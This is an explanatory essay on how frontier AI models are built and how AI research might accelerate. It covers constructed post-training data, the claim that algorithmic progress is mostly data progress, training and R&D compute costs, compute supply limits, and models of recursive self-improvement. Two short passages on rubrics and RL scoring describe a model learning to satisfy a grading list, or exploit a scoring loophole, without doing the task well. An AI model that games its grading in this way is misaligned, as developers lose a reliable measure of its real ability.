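Filtering can only select from text that already exists. The web contains many finished spreadsheets, for example, but few records of the steps an analyst took to build one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this a problem of coverage, meaning that the collection lacks examples of a skill altogether. Better filters can't supply the missing examples, so laboratories have to construct much of the data for post-training.

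Expert demonstrations are the most direct form. A laboratory pays an expert to do a task and record how they did it, and the model learns to imitate the record. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. Data companies have changed their recruitment accordingly. Scale AI, for example, used to rely on large numbers of ordinary online workers and now looks for people with professional qualifications.

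Grading rubrics are useful when a task has many acceptable answers. For a financial model, an expert might list requirements such as clearly stated assumptions and a balance sheet that balances. Another AI model can then use the list to grade thousands of attempts. This takes less of the expert's time than writing thousands of answers, but the AI model being trained may learn to satisfy the list without doing the job well.

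An RL environment takes more work to build because it needs a task, a place where the model can act and a way to score the result automatically. The startup Mechanize makes environments out of real software. In one common type, the model must reproduce an existing program, and software checks whether the copy behaves like the original. Other companies build imitations of websites such as Amazon or Airbnb, where a model can practise making purchases and bookings without affecting real customers.

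Expanding this takes much more human work than expanding web cleaning, since each new skill may need its own tasks, experts and scoring. Mistakes also do more damage, because a scoring program with a loophole rewards the model for exploiting it, while a bad web filter loses some useful pages.

The Olmo team still did some cleaning when it collected worked solutions written by other models, removing answers that were empty, cut short or repetitive. Constructed data can also help before post-training. In two otherwise similar 100-billion-token training runs, including worked reasoning and instructions raised Olmo's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

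### Is most algorithmic progress really progress in data?

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress (growth in algorithmic efficiency), and that forecasts should count data separately. Millidge relies mainly on experience in the field and admits to having no detailed evidence.

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, released in 2025, which has almost the same design and training method as Llama 2, from 2023, but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure. Llama 2's data were mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also points to the money that laboratories spend on experts, and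 to the small Phi models, which did well for their size after training on carefully prepared text.

Olmo's trial runs support the point about closeness to the benchmarks. The math data that helped most per token consisted of variations on training problems from the MATH benchmark, and it slightly lowered the MMLU score. But the comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 isn't controlled. A model that trains on more tokens also uses more compute, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to better data.

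Millidge proposed a fairer test, in which old and new model designs are trained on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, reports a similar experiment. It combined model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and measured how much compute each combination needed to reach the same average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with a factor of 3.7 for moving from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one.

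That is good evidence for Millidge's claim at a small scale, but the largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, about 50 million times fewer than the biggest pretraining runs. The data advantage may well shrink at larger scales, for the reason Mohri and colleagues found. Improvements to model design may become more valuable, because many of them keep very large training runs stable or affordable, a benefit that can't show up in a small experiment. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 collection with a lot of code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the 2019 data, possibly because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

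The experiment also leaves most of the measured progress unexplained. Using the new data and the new recipe together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Epoch AI's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, which would be a factor of a million over the same period. Some of the gap may come from techniques the experiment left out, such as post-training, expert-written data and synthetic data. The estimate may also be too high, or some improvements in model design may only help at larger scales.

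Epoch AI finds Millidge's argument plausible but doubts that data can account for everything. Some studies tried to exclude models that had learned from other models' output, and still found very fast progress. On the other hand, models improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than methods that need larger runs would.

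The dispute is partly about whether to classify an improvement as data or as algorithms. FineWeb-Edu's filter changes only the data, but someone had to invent the filter, so it could count as either. Reinforcement learning with automatic scoring, which Millidge counts as the main real algorithmic advance of recent years, needs both a training method and a supply of good environments.

If Millidge is right, the pace of progress depends heavily on how quickly laboratories can get better data. Millidge takes this as a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat later, because paying experts to cover one skill after another is slow and expensive. This may not hold for pretraining data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, notes that many past improvements came from trying different datasets and measuring the results, which automated researchers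 could do.

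## What does it cost to train a large model?

Renting the chips to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would cost about $17 million. The leading developers still spend billions of dollars a year on compute for research and development, mainly because they run many experiments for every model they release.

### Counting the calculations

The number of operations (single additions or multiplications) in a training run is approximately

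6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by some number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those add to the operation count.

The example therefore needs 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the run takes about 8.3 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $17 million. With 20,000 chips, it would finish in about 17 days.

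Chips don't run at full speed during training. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can in theory perform almost 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but it sometimes has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips. The example assumes about 40% of the maximum speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining on a version of the H100 with slower connections, at a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With those numbers, the example would cost between $14 million and $67 million.

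Olmo's larger model, with 32 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens, needed roughly 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the same formula. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the model's pretraining at about 1.05 million H100 chip-hours, so each chip performed around 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a little under a third of its maximum. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $2.1 million.

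Reinforcement learning takes more compute than the formula suggests, because the model must also generate its answers. Answers from Olmo's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed. The chips that updated the model were idle about three-quarters of the time. Partly for this reason, the last stages of training used 17 times as much energy for the larger reasoning model as for the version that answers directly.

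xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At the example's speed and price, that run would take almost 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million. Newer models may have used more, but their developers have published too little for outsiders to tell.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

Even $700 million is small compared with what a leading developer spends on research. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. It separately estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost only about $500 million of that. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

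Denain and Wu, who also work with Epoch AI, looked for the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both companies had to disclose their R&D compute spending, which over one year was $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations in the final training run of each released model and converted it into dollars, as in the example above.

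Two open projects offer more direct evidence, because their developers logged the time each chip spent on each run.

| Developer or model | What the share counts | Share taken by final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | R&D compute spending | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | R&D compute spending | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | R&D compute spending | 22.6% |
| Olmo 3 | Chip-hours, without data generation | 17.8% |
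| Moshi, a speech model | Chip-hours, without the underlying text model | Under 4% |

The company figures are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than long final runs because they crash more often and leave gaps between jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

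Olmo's development and final runs together took 8.34 million chip-hours, which happens to be almost exactly the number in the example. At $2 an hour, they would have cost $17 million, with only $3 million of that for the final runs. Generating training data took another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip.

Experiments took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, where the final run is very large, but more than 91% for every stage of post-training. The share was highest for midtraining and data mixing, at 97.5%, so the team used about 39 chip-hours on experiments for each one in the final runs. Much of the work of choosing data therefore requires compute, so a shortage of chips would slow data preparation as well as training.

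Morrison and colleagues attribute development's high overall share of compute to the number of stages, each with its own settings to try out. Development took only about half the compute for earlier models from the same institute, which had simpler post-training.

Developing a model also takes more compute, relative to its final training run, when the design is new. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of Moshi, a model for real-time spoken conversation that the French laboratory Kyutai built over nine months. Developing its fairly standard text model took 6.5 times as much compute as that model's final run. For the main speech model, which had a new design, the ratio was about 40.

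Design and tuning used 71% of the compute for Moshi's new parts. Almost 14% went to debugging and failed runs, and another 11% to safety analysis and tests of whether each part of the design is necessary. Most of the 3,534 training runs were small, and 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the compute. A developer would therefore save much more compute by avoiding a few large mistakes than by cutting small trials.

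If developing new methods is expensive, companies that follow the leaders should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's figure fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

The final training run can shrink while research spending rises. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. How far AI researchers could make do with fewer experiments matters more than the price of any single run.

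### How costs have grown and where the money goes

The cost of a training run also depends on what is counted. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final run of GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $40 million in electricity and lost hardware value. Chips lose about 28% of their value in a year as better ones appear, and the estimate includes only the loss over the few months of the run. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million, so a newcomer without chips or a rental contract would have had to spend about 20 times as much.

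Estimates based on public rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those from the first method. Large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals, so rental prices probably overstate what they pay.

By the first method, the cost of the largest final runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. If that trend continued, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Grok 4, released in mid-2025, cost $700 million at rental prices. By the first method it cost perhaps half that, which is close to the trend's prediction of around $310 million for that date.

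Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and staff, of GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Computing hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total and energy 2% to 6%. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49%, or 19% to 33% not counting the company shares that form much of their pay. These figures rest on lists of contributors and guesses about what share of their time each person spent on the model.

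This estimate of the staff share may be too high for today's developers. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, whereas the later estimates for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax imply multiples of about 4 to 10. If staff cost a third of the budget at a multiple of 2, they would cost only an eleventh at a multiple of 10, assuming the final run and the staff stayed the same. More experiments would probably need more people, though. Epoch AI's figures from company accounts fall between a third and an eleventh, with staff at 15% of MiniMax's total expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 23% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year.

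If AI systems did the research for free, most developers would therefore save a third or less of the cost of a new model, though they might still produce it much faster.

The most detailed official figures for a leading developer come from Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates from the filing that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown of that second amount. If final training runs took between 10% and 23% of it, as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, they would have cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in six months.

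Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, according to the amended filing cited in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion for the 2026 period, more than half of it in the third quarter. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

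### How long a training run takes

Spending more on chips can shorten a training run, but developers have mostly used the extra computing power to train larger models, and their runs have become longer. Epoch AI studied 38 language models that were among the five largest when they were released, and found that training time had grown about 40% a year since 2020. The fitted trend gives a typical length of about two months in early 2023, four and a half months in mid-2025 and more than seven months at the end of 2026. Individual runs can differ widely from the trend.

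Longer runs eventually stop being worthwhile, because a run depends on the chips and methods available when it began. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. A run of *L* years performs an amount of computing proportional to *L*, but it has to start *L* years before the release. If chips and methods together become *g* times as efficient each year, the starting point is worse by a factor of *g*<sup>*L*</sup>, so the value of the run is proportional to

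*L* / *g*<sup>*L*</sup>.

This is largest when *L* = 1 / ln *g*. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, so *g* is about 4 and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. An 18-month run would achieve only about 70% as much, despite using the chips for about twice as long.

If the trend in training times continues, the largest runs would reach this limit around May 2027, although Epoch AI's estimates range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth could slow once developers reach the limit, though they could compensate by using more chips at once.

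The limit also depends on how fast methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's more recent best guess, the best length for a training run would be only 4.6 months. Faster research favours shorter runs because developers gain more by waiting for the next improvement than by starting early. The calculation assumes that progress is steady and that a run can't use improvements made after it starts. Developers can add new chips partway through a run, however, which makes longer runs somewhat more attractive.

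### What limits the supply of compute

The training compute of the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the supply of chips is growing now. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This is the growth rate of new sales, not of the total stock of chips, but the stock will eventually grow at the same rate if sales keep growing this fast.

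OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the supply of AI compute by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that select advertisements and social media posts used much of the rest.

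Companies can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world total for long. If two companies started with 20% of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that continuing to quadruple their compute every year would then require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy.

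Money may become a limit before then. The largest cloud companies plan to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and some of that pays for leases and power contracts for future sites. In June, Epoch AI projected that the investment spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would need to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding.

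So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annual revenue rate was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of this debt pays for Google-designed chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $30 billion of that. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without the guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The other $15.2 billion of the total pays for five data centres, and Google will cover some of the losses if the tenant stops paying rent.

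Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. One company's loans are weak evidence about a whole industry, especially when most of them depend on two rich suppliers, but other evidence also supports this conclusion. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, whereas a shortage of money would more likely have lowered them. Anthropic also reports that customers want more computing than it has.

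Chip factories are one physical limit. In 2025, the scarce parts were high-speed memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into a single unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Factories could produce enough of the processors themselves. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

Finished chips then need electricity. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the demand of New York State. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years before, and the company forecasts more than 10 gigawatts for 2027.

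Power is a cheap input that can still delay an entire project. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so developers can easily afford the electricity. It is harder to find a site with a large grid connection, the necessary permits and a builder who can start soon. Anthropic's five sites belong to several developers, so construction can proceed in parallel.

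Even so, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But companies have to plan this growth well in advance. Anthropic's filing describes buying capacity 12 to 18 months before use. When demand exceeds the plan, the company has to rent extra chips at short notice, usually at a higher price.

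## Why would self-improving AI move progress from human pace to machine pace?

If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, a developer could get more research done by running more copies of them, without hiring and training people. The time between improvements would then depend mainly on the chips available and how long the calculations take. Whether progress would also keep getting faster is a separate question, although early versions of the argument did not separate the two.

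### The argument and its history

In its modern form, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will become able to do all the research and engineering that produces better AI, about as well as the best people.
2. Developers will run enough of these systems to supply far more research effort than human staff do.
3. More research effort will produce better AI software sooner, even if the number of chips stays the same.
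4. Better software will make the AI researchers more numerous or more capable, which adds to the effort behind the next improvement.
5. Research effort will grow faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

If all five are true, progress keeps speeding up even if the stock of chips doesn't grow. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. For progress to move to machine pace, only the first three need to be true.

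The idea goes back to the British mathematician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. Good thought someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century. But after a machine designs one better successor, the next improvement might be much harder, and Good assumes in this passage that it wouldn't be.

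Human knowledge has grown enormously, but the brains producing it have stayed roughly the same. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that progress might follow a different course if an AI could rewrite its own algorithms, because each improvement could help it make further ones. Yudkowsky compares this to a bond. An investor who spends the interest earns the same amount every year, while one who reinvests it earns more each year. He concludes that self-improvement should either stall quickly or accelerate very fast, because a steady pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

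The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky that year and expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought various people would invent and improve various technologies over decades, each making others possible. To settle the debate, they would have needed to know how much further progress an improvement in AI would bring. Yudkowsky made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), calling it "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

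Later researchers modelled the question mathematically. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework was an early formal model of how quickly AI might take off, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. They held chips constant because many sceptics had objected that AI couldn't improve quickly when making better chips is slow. They considered sustained acceleration from software alone reasonably likely, but far from certain.

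### What counts as recursive self-improvement?

People use the term for very different things. Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to mean an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to any case where AI contributes to AI research, even if people still do almost all the work and the gains soon fade. His usage includes both AI that modifies itself and AI that builds a new system.

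Anthropic has used both a weak and a strong definition of recursive self-improvement. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the company's May 2026 research agenda reported signs of AI helping to speed up AI research and called this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which the company says doesn't exist yet. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios there was a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

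Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and separate two claims that the term often blurs. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress speeds up even though outside inputs, such as staff and chips, stay fixed. Companies might keep employing people after research becomes automatable, because of regulation or because they are slow to change. Even complete automation doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating.

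A toy example from Forethought shows why. Suppose a fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, the four AI researchers then running need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though no human is involved. If the three doublings took 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, progress would speed up, with the doublings lasting 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months.

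### What machine pace would mean

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run many copies. The model in the earlier example has 100 billion parameters and trains on 20,000 chips for 17 days. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for this model. At the speed assumed for training, the same chips could produce 40 million tokens a second, enough for 3 million copies that each write ten words a second. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. At a tenth of the efficiency, they could run 300,000 copies, which is in line with Forethought's estimate of hundreds of thousands for a leading model in early 2025.

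Each copy could also do more work than a person. A copy writing ten words a second would be 20 times as fast as the human writer Kandpal and Raffel assumed, who writes 30 words a minute. Working all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 would multiply its output by another 4.2. One copy could therefore produce as much text in a week as 84 such writers.

However, the amount of text AI systems produce doesn't measure how much research they do. Forethought warns that the first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then be worth only a few thousand experts. That might still be more top researchers than any AI company employs, and the cost of running them would fall as efficiency improved.

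Skills would also spread faster. A new employee may need months to learn how a company's software works, and the next one has to start from scratch. If training teaches a model the same thing, every copy has the skill as soon as the developer loads the new parameters. A company could also move 100,000 copies from one problem to another in an afternoon, which no research manager can do with people.

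But copies of one model share its blind spots. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI agents are currently many instances with the same training, and that a self-improving system would need more diversity. If thousands of copies produce the same idea, most of the extra effort is wasted.

Faster thinking avoids some of this duplication. A team with four times as many researchers may only make progress twice as fast, because they get in one another's way. If the original team thought four times as fast, it could make progress four times as fast, provided its experiments kept up. But speed can replace parallel work only up to a point. I. J. Good expected computer signals to be perhaps a million times as fast as the brain's, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to do an enormous number of things at once.

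### Which stages could run at machine pace?

Anthropic expects that if AI systems built their own successors, the pace of progress would depend entirely on the available compute and how quickly the systems found more efficient methods. Some stages of building a model would speed up more than others.

| Stage | What AI researchers could do at machine pace | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
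| Choosing what to try | Read results, propose ideas and rank them | Decisions that a company leaves to people |
| Preparing web text | Write filters, inspect samples and label examples | Bulk processing and small training runs to compare collections |
| Trial runs | Write the code, launch the runs, fix bugs and interpret results | The calculations, and waiting for free chips |
| Pretraining | Monitor the run and restart it after a fault | Weeks or months of calculations |
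| Post-training | Write tasks, model answers and scoring programs | Generating attempts, and collecting facts from outside the laboratory |
| Testing and release | Write and run tests, and search the results for problems | Long tests and human approval |
| Adding chips | Plan purchases and improve designs | Factories, construction and electricity |

Cleaning web text is already close to machine pace, since people mostly choose the rules and compare the results. Many copies of an AI researcher could read thousands of rejected pages and correct a bad rule within minutes. But they would still have to train models on the new collection to find out whether it was better.

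The pace of post-training would vary more from skill to skill. Software can check immediately whether a program runs faster than before, so a model can practise speeding up programs as quickly as the chips allow. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A model that needs such results to learn from would have to wait for them.

The same difficulty affects research. Salvaggio cites a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgment. A program's running time is such a signal, but nothing comparable measures whether a research question is worth asking. If people have to judge that for every experiment, they will limit the pace of research, however quickly AI does the rest. Anthropic has found that human code review became a bottleneck as AI wrote more of the code.

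Suppose a new model takes 300 days to develop: people spend 120 days thinking, programming and reviewing, and trial runs and the final run take 90 days each. If AI did the human part instantly, development would take 180 days, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Any further gain would require fewer or shorter runs, or more chips. If the AI researchers found methods that needed only a third as much computing, and the developer used the whole gain to shorten the runs, development would take 60 days. Development at machine pace can therefore keep getting faster, although developers have so far mostly preferred training larger models to shortening runs.

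Progress could also come in bursts if AI were good at improving only some parts of training. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Even if the first process came to need no compute, the run would only be twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs.

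### A model of the feedback

Most recent work on self-improvement starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe technological progress. In each unit of time, algorithmic efficiency *A* increases by an amount proportional to

*L*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>,

where *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>*β*</sup> times as long as the last.

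Better algorithms don't increase the number of human researchers. If *β* is 1 and the staff stays the same size, the first doubling might take six months, the second a year and the third two years. A company has to keep hiring to maintain a steady pace.

AI researchers would change this. If they do all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2<sup>*λ*</sup> with each doubling. Harder ideas slow it down by a factor of 2<sup>*β*</sup>. Overall, each doubling takes

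2<sup>*β*−*λ*</sup>

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, or in other words if

*r* = *λ*/*β* > 1.

The ratio *r*, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, assuming that effort grows at a steady rate. Researchers can therefore estimate it from the history of human research, before AI takes over that research. Some of the available estimates are above 1 and others are below it. Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + *λ* − *β*, which exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio does.

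Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days. The table compares two possibilities.

| | *λ* = 1, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | 2 | 0.5 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.71 times | 1.41 times |
| First five doublings, in days | 30, 21, 15, 11, 7.5 | 30, 42, 60, 85, 120 |
| Time to become 32 times as efficient | 84 days | 337 days |
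| Time to become 1,024 times as efficient | 99 days | About 6 years |

In the accelerating case, all future doublings together take only about 102 days, so the equation implies infinite efficiency at the end of that period. Physical limits and other obstacles would intervene first, so the equation can only describe progress up to that point.

Even when progress slows down, it may be fast by today's standards. Forethought considers a case where *r* is 0.7, *λ* is 1, and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes AI software about 30 times as good in under a year. Forethought very roughly estimates that AI now improves by a similar amount each year, with the help of new and better chips. So even if self-improvement "fizzles" and nobody adds any chips, AI could keep improving at about today's pace for a year or so.

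The model supports only part of Yudkowsky's argument. A perfectly steady pace does require *r* to be exactly 1. But if *r* were 0.95 and *λ* were 1, each doubling would take only about 4% longer than the last, and the tenth would take less than 40% longer than the first. Values of *r* close to 1 would produce nearly steady progress for a long time, so self-improvement needn't explode or fade quickly.

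Another weakness is the assumption that research effort rises as fast as efficiency. Experiments also need chips, and some tasks may still need people. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the returns to research, *r*, by how much algorithmic efficiency raises AI's abilities and by how much those abilities raise research effort. Progress speeds up only if the product exceeds 1. If *r* is 2 but a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.4% to research effort, the product is 0.8 and progress slows.

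On the other hand, the simple model may underestimate AI because it assumes that better software only adds more researchers of the same quality. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, and that developers could also make the AI researchers smarter. Forethought tries to include this by counting a gain in ability as a doubling if it raises research output as much as doubling efficiency would. But nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

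Ord also objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when it comes in rounds because AI researchers can't benefit from a better successor until it exists. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that progress could only become infinite by a fixed date if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough. If each round must take at least a week, for example, progress can still become extraordinarily fast, but not infinite.

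This suggests that a temporary acceleration could take AI progress from human pace to machine pace. Human research first improves AI at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises. Ord thinks that once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth may well settle at a much higher steady rate, then level off as AI approaches some limit.

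### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI could develop better software, design better chips, or work with robots to build more chips.

| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Bottleneck it could relieve | Typical delay | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
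| Software | Research at AI developers | Research labour, the compute needed for a given ability, and some kinds of data | About 3 months to train a new model, less for post-training | About 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and manufacturers, and at the companies that equip them | The computing power of each chip | Many months to adapt factories and produce new chips | About 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
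| Chip production | Mining materials, and building and running chip factories | The number of chips | Years to build a factory | About 10<sup>5</sup>-fold with energy available on Earth |

The last column gives rough guesses at how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. For software, matching human learning efficiency would give a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, if training the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10<sup>29</sup> operations and a person's learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup>. The remaining factor of 10<sup>7</sup> is an even more uncertain estimate of how much better than the human brain an algorithm could be.

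The software loop would probably start first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI developers already have their own code, records and staff. It could relieve a shortage of researchers almost as soon as a capable enough model existed. It could also relieve a shortage of training compute by finding methods that need less of it. For data, it could produce better filters, practice tasks and synthetic examples, but it couldn't produce the results of events that haven't happened yet.

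Three months for a new model may be optimistic, because the largest runs now typically take more than six months. But faster research would favour shorter runs, and a developer could improve a model through post-training in the meantime.

Automating chip research would be harder. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices at companies outside the AI industry, so AI developers have little of it to train on. Many experiments also have to be done physically. Some new chip designs can be made in existing factories and could arrive fairly soon. Others need new manufacturing equipment, and Ord estimates that a successor to today's most advanced machines for printing chip patterns would take decades to develop.

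The production loop would come last because it needs capable robots as well as capable software. It is the one that could directly relieve the shortages of memory and advanced packaging that limit the supply of AI chips. But robots that build factories wouldn't by themselves speed up grid connections or permits.

The production loop is the slowest, but it may be the most likely to keep accelerating. Forethought puts the chance at about 80%, compared with 65% for chip technology and 50% for software, setting aside obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. Software research is less predictable, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI improves. If the software loop stopped accelerating, the chip technology and production loops could still speed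 up AI progress later, over years instead of months.

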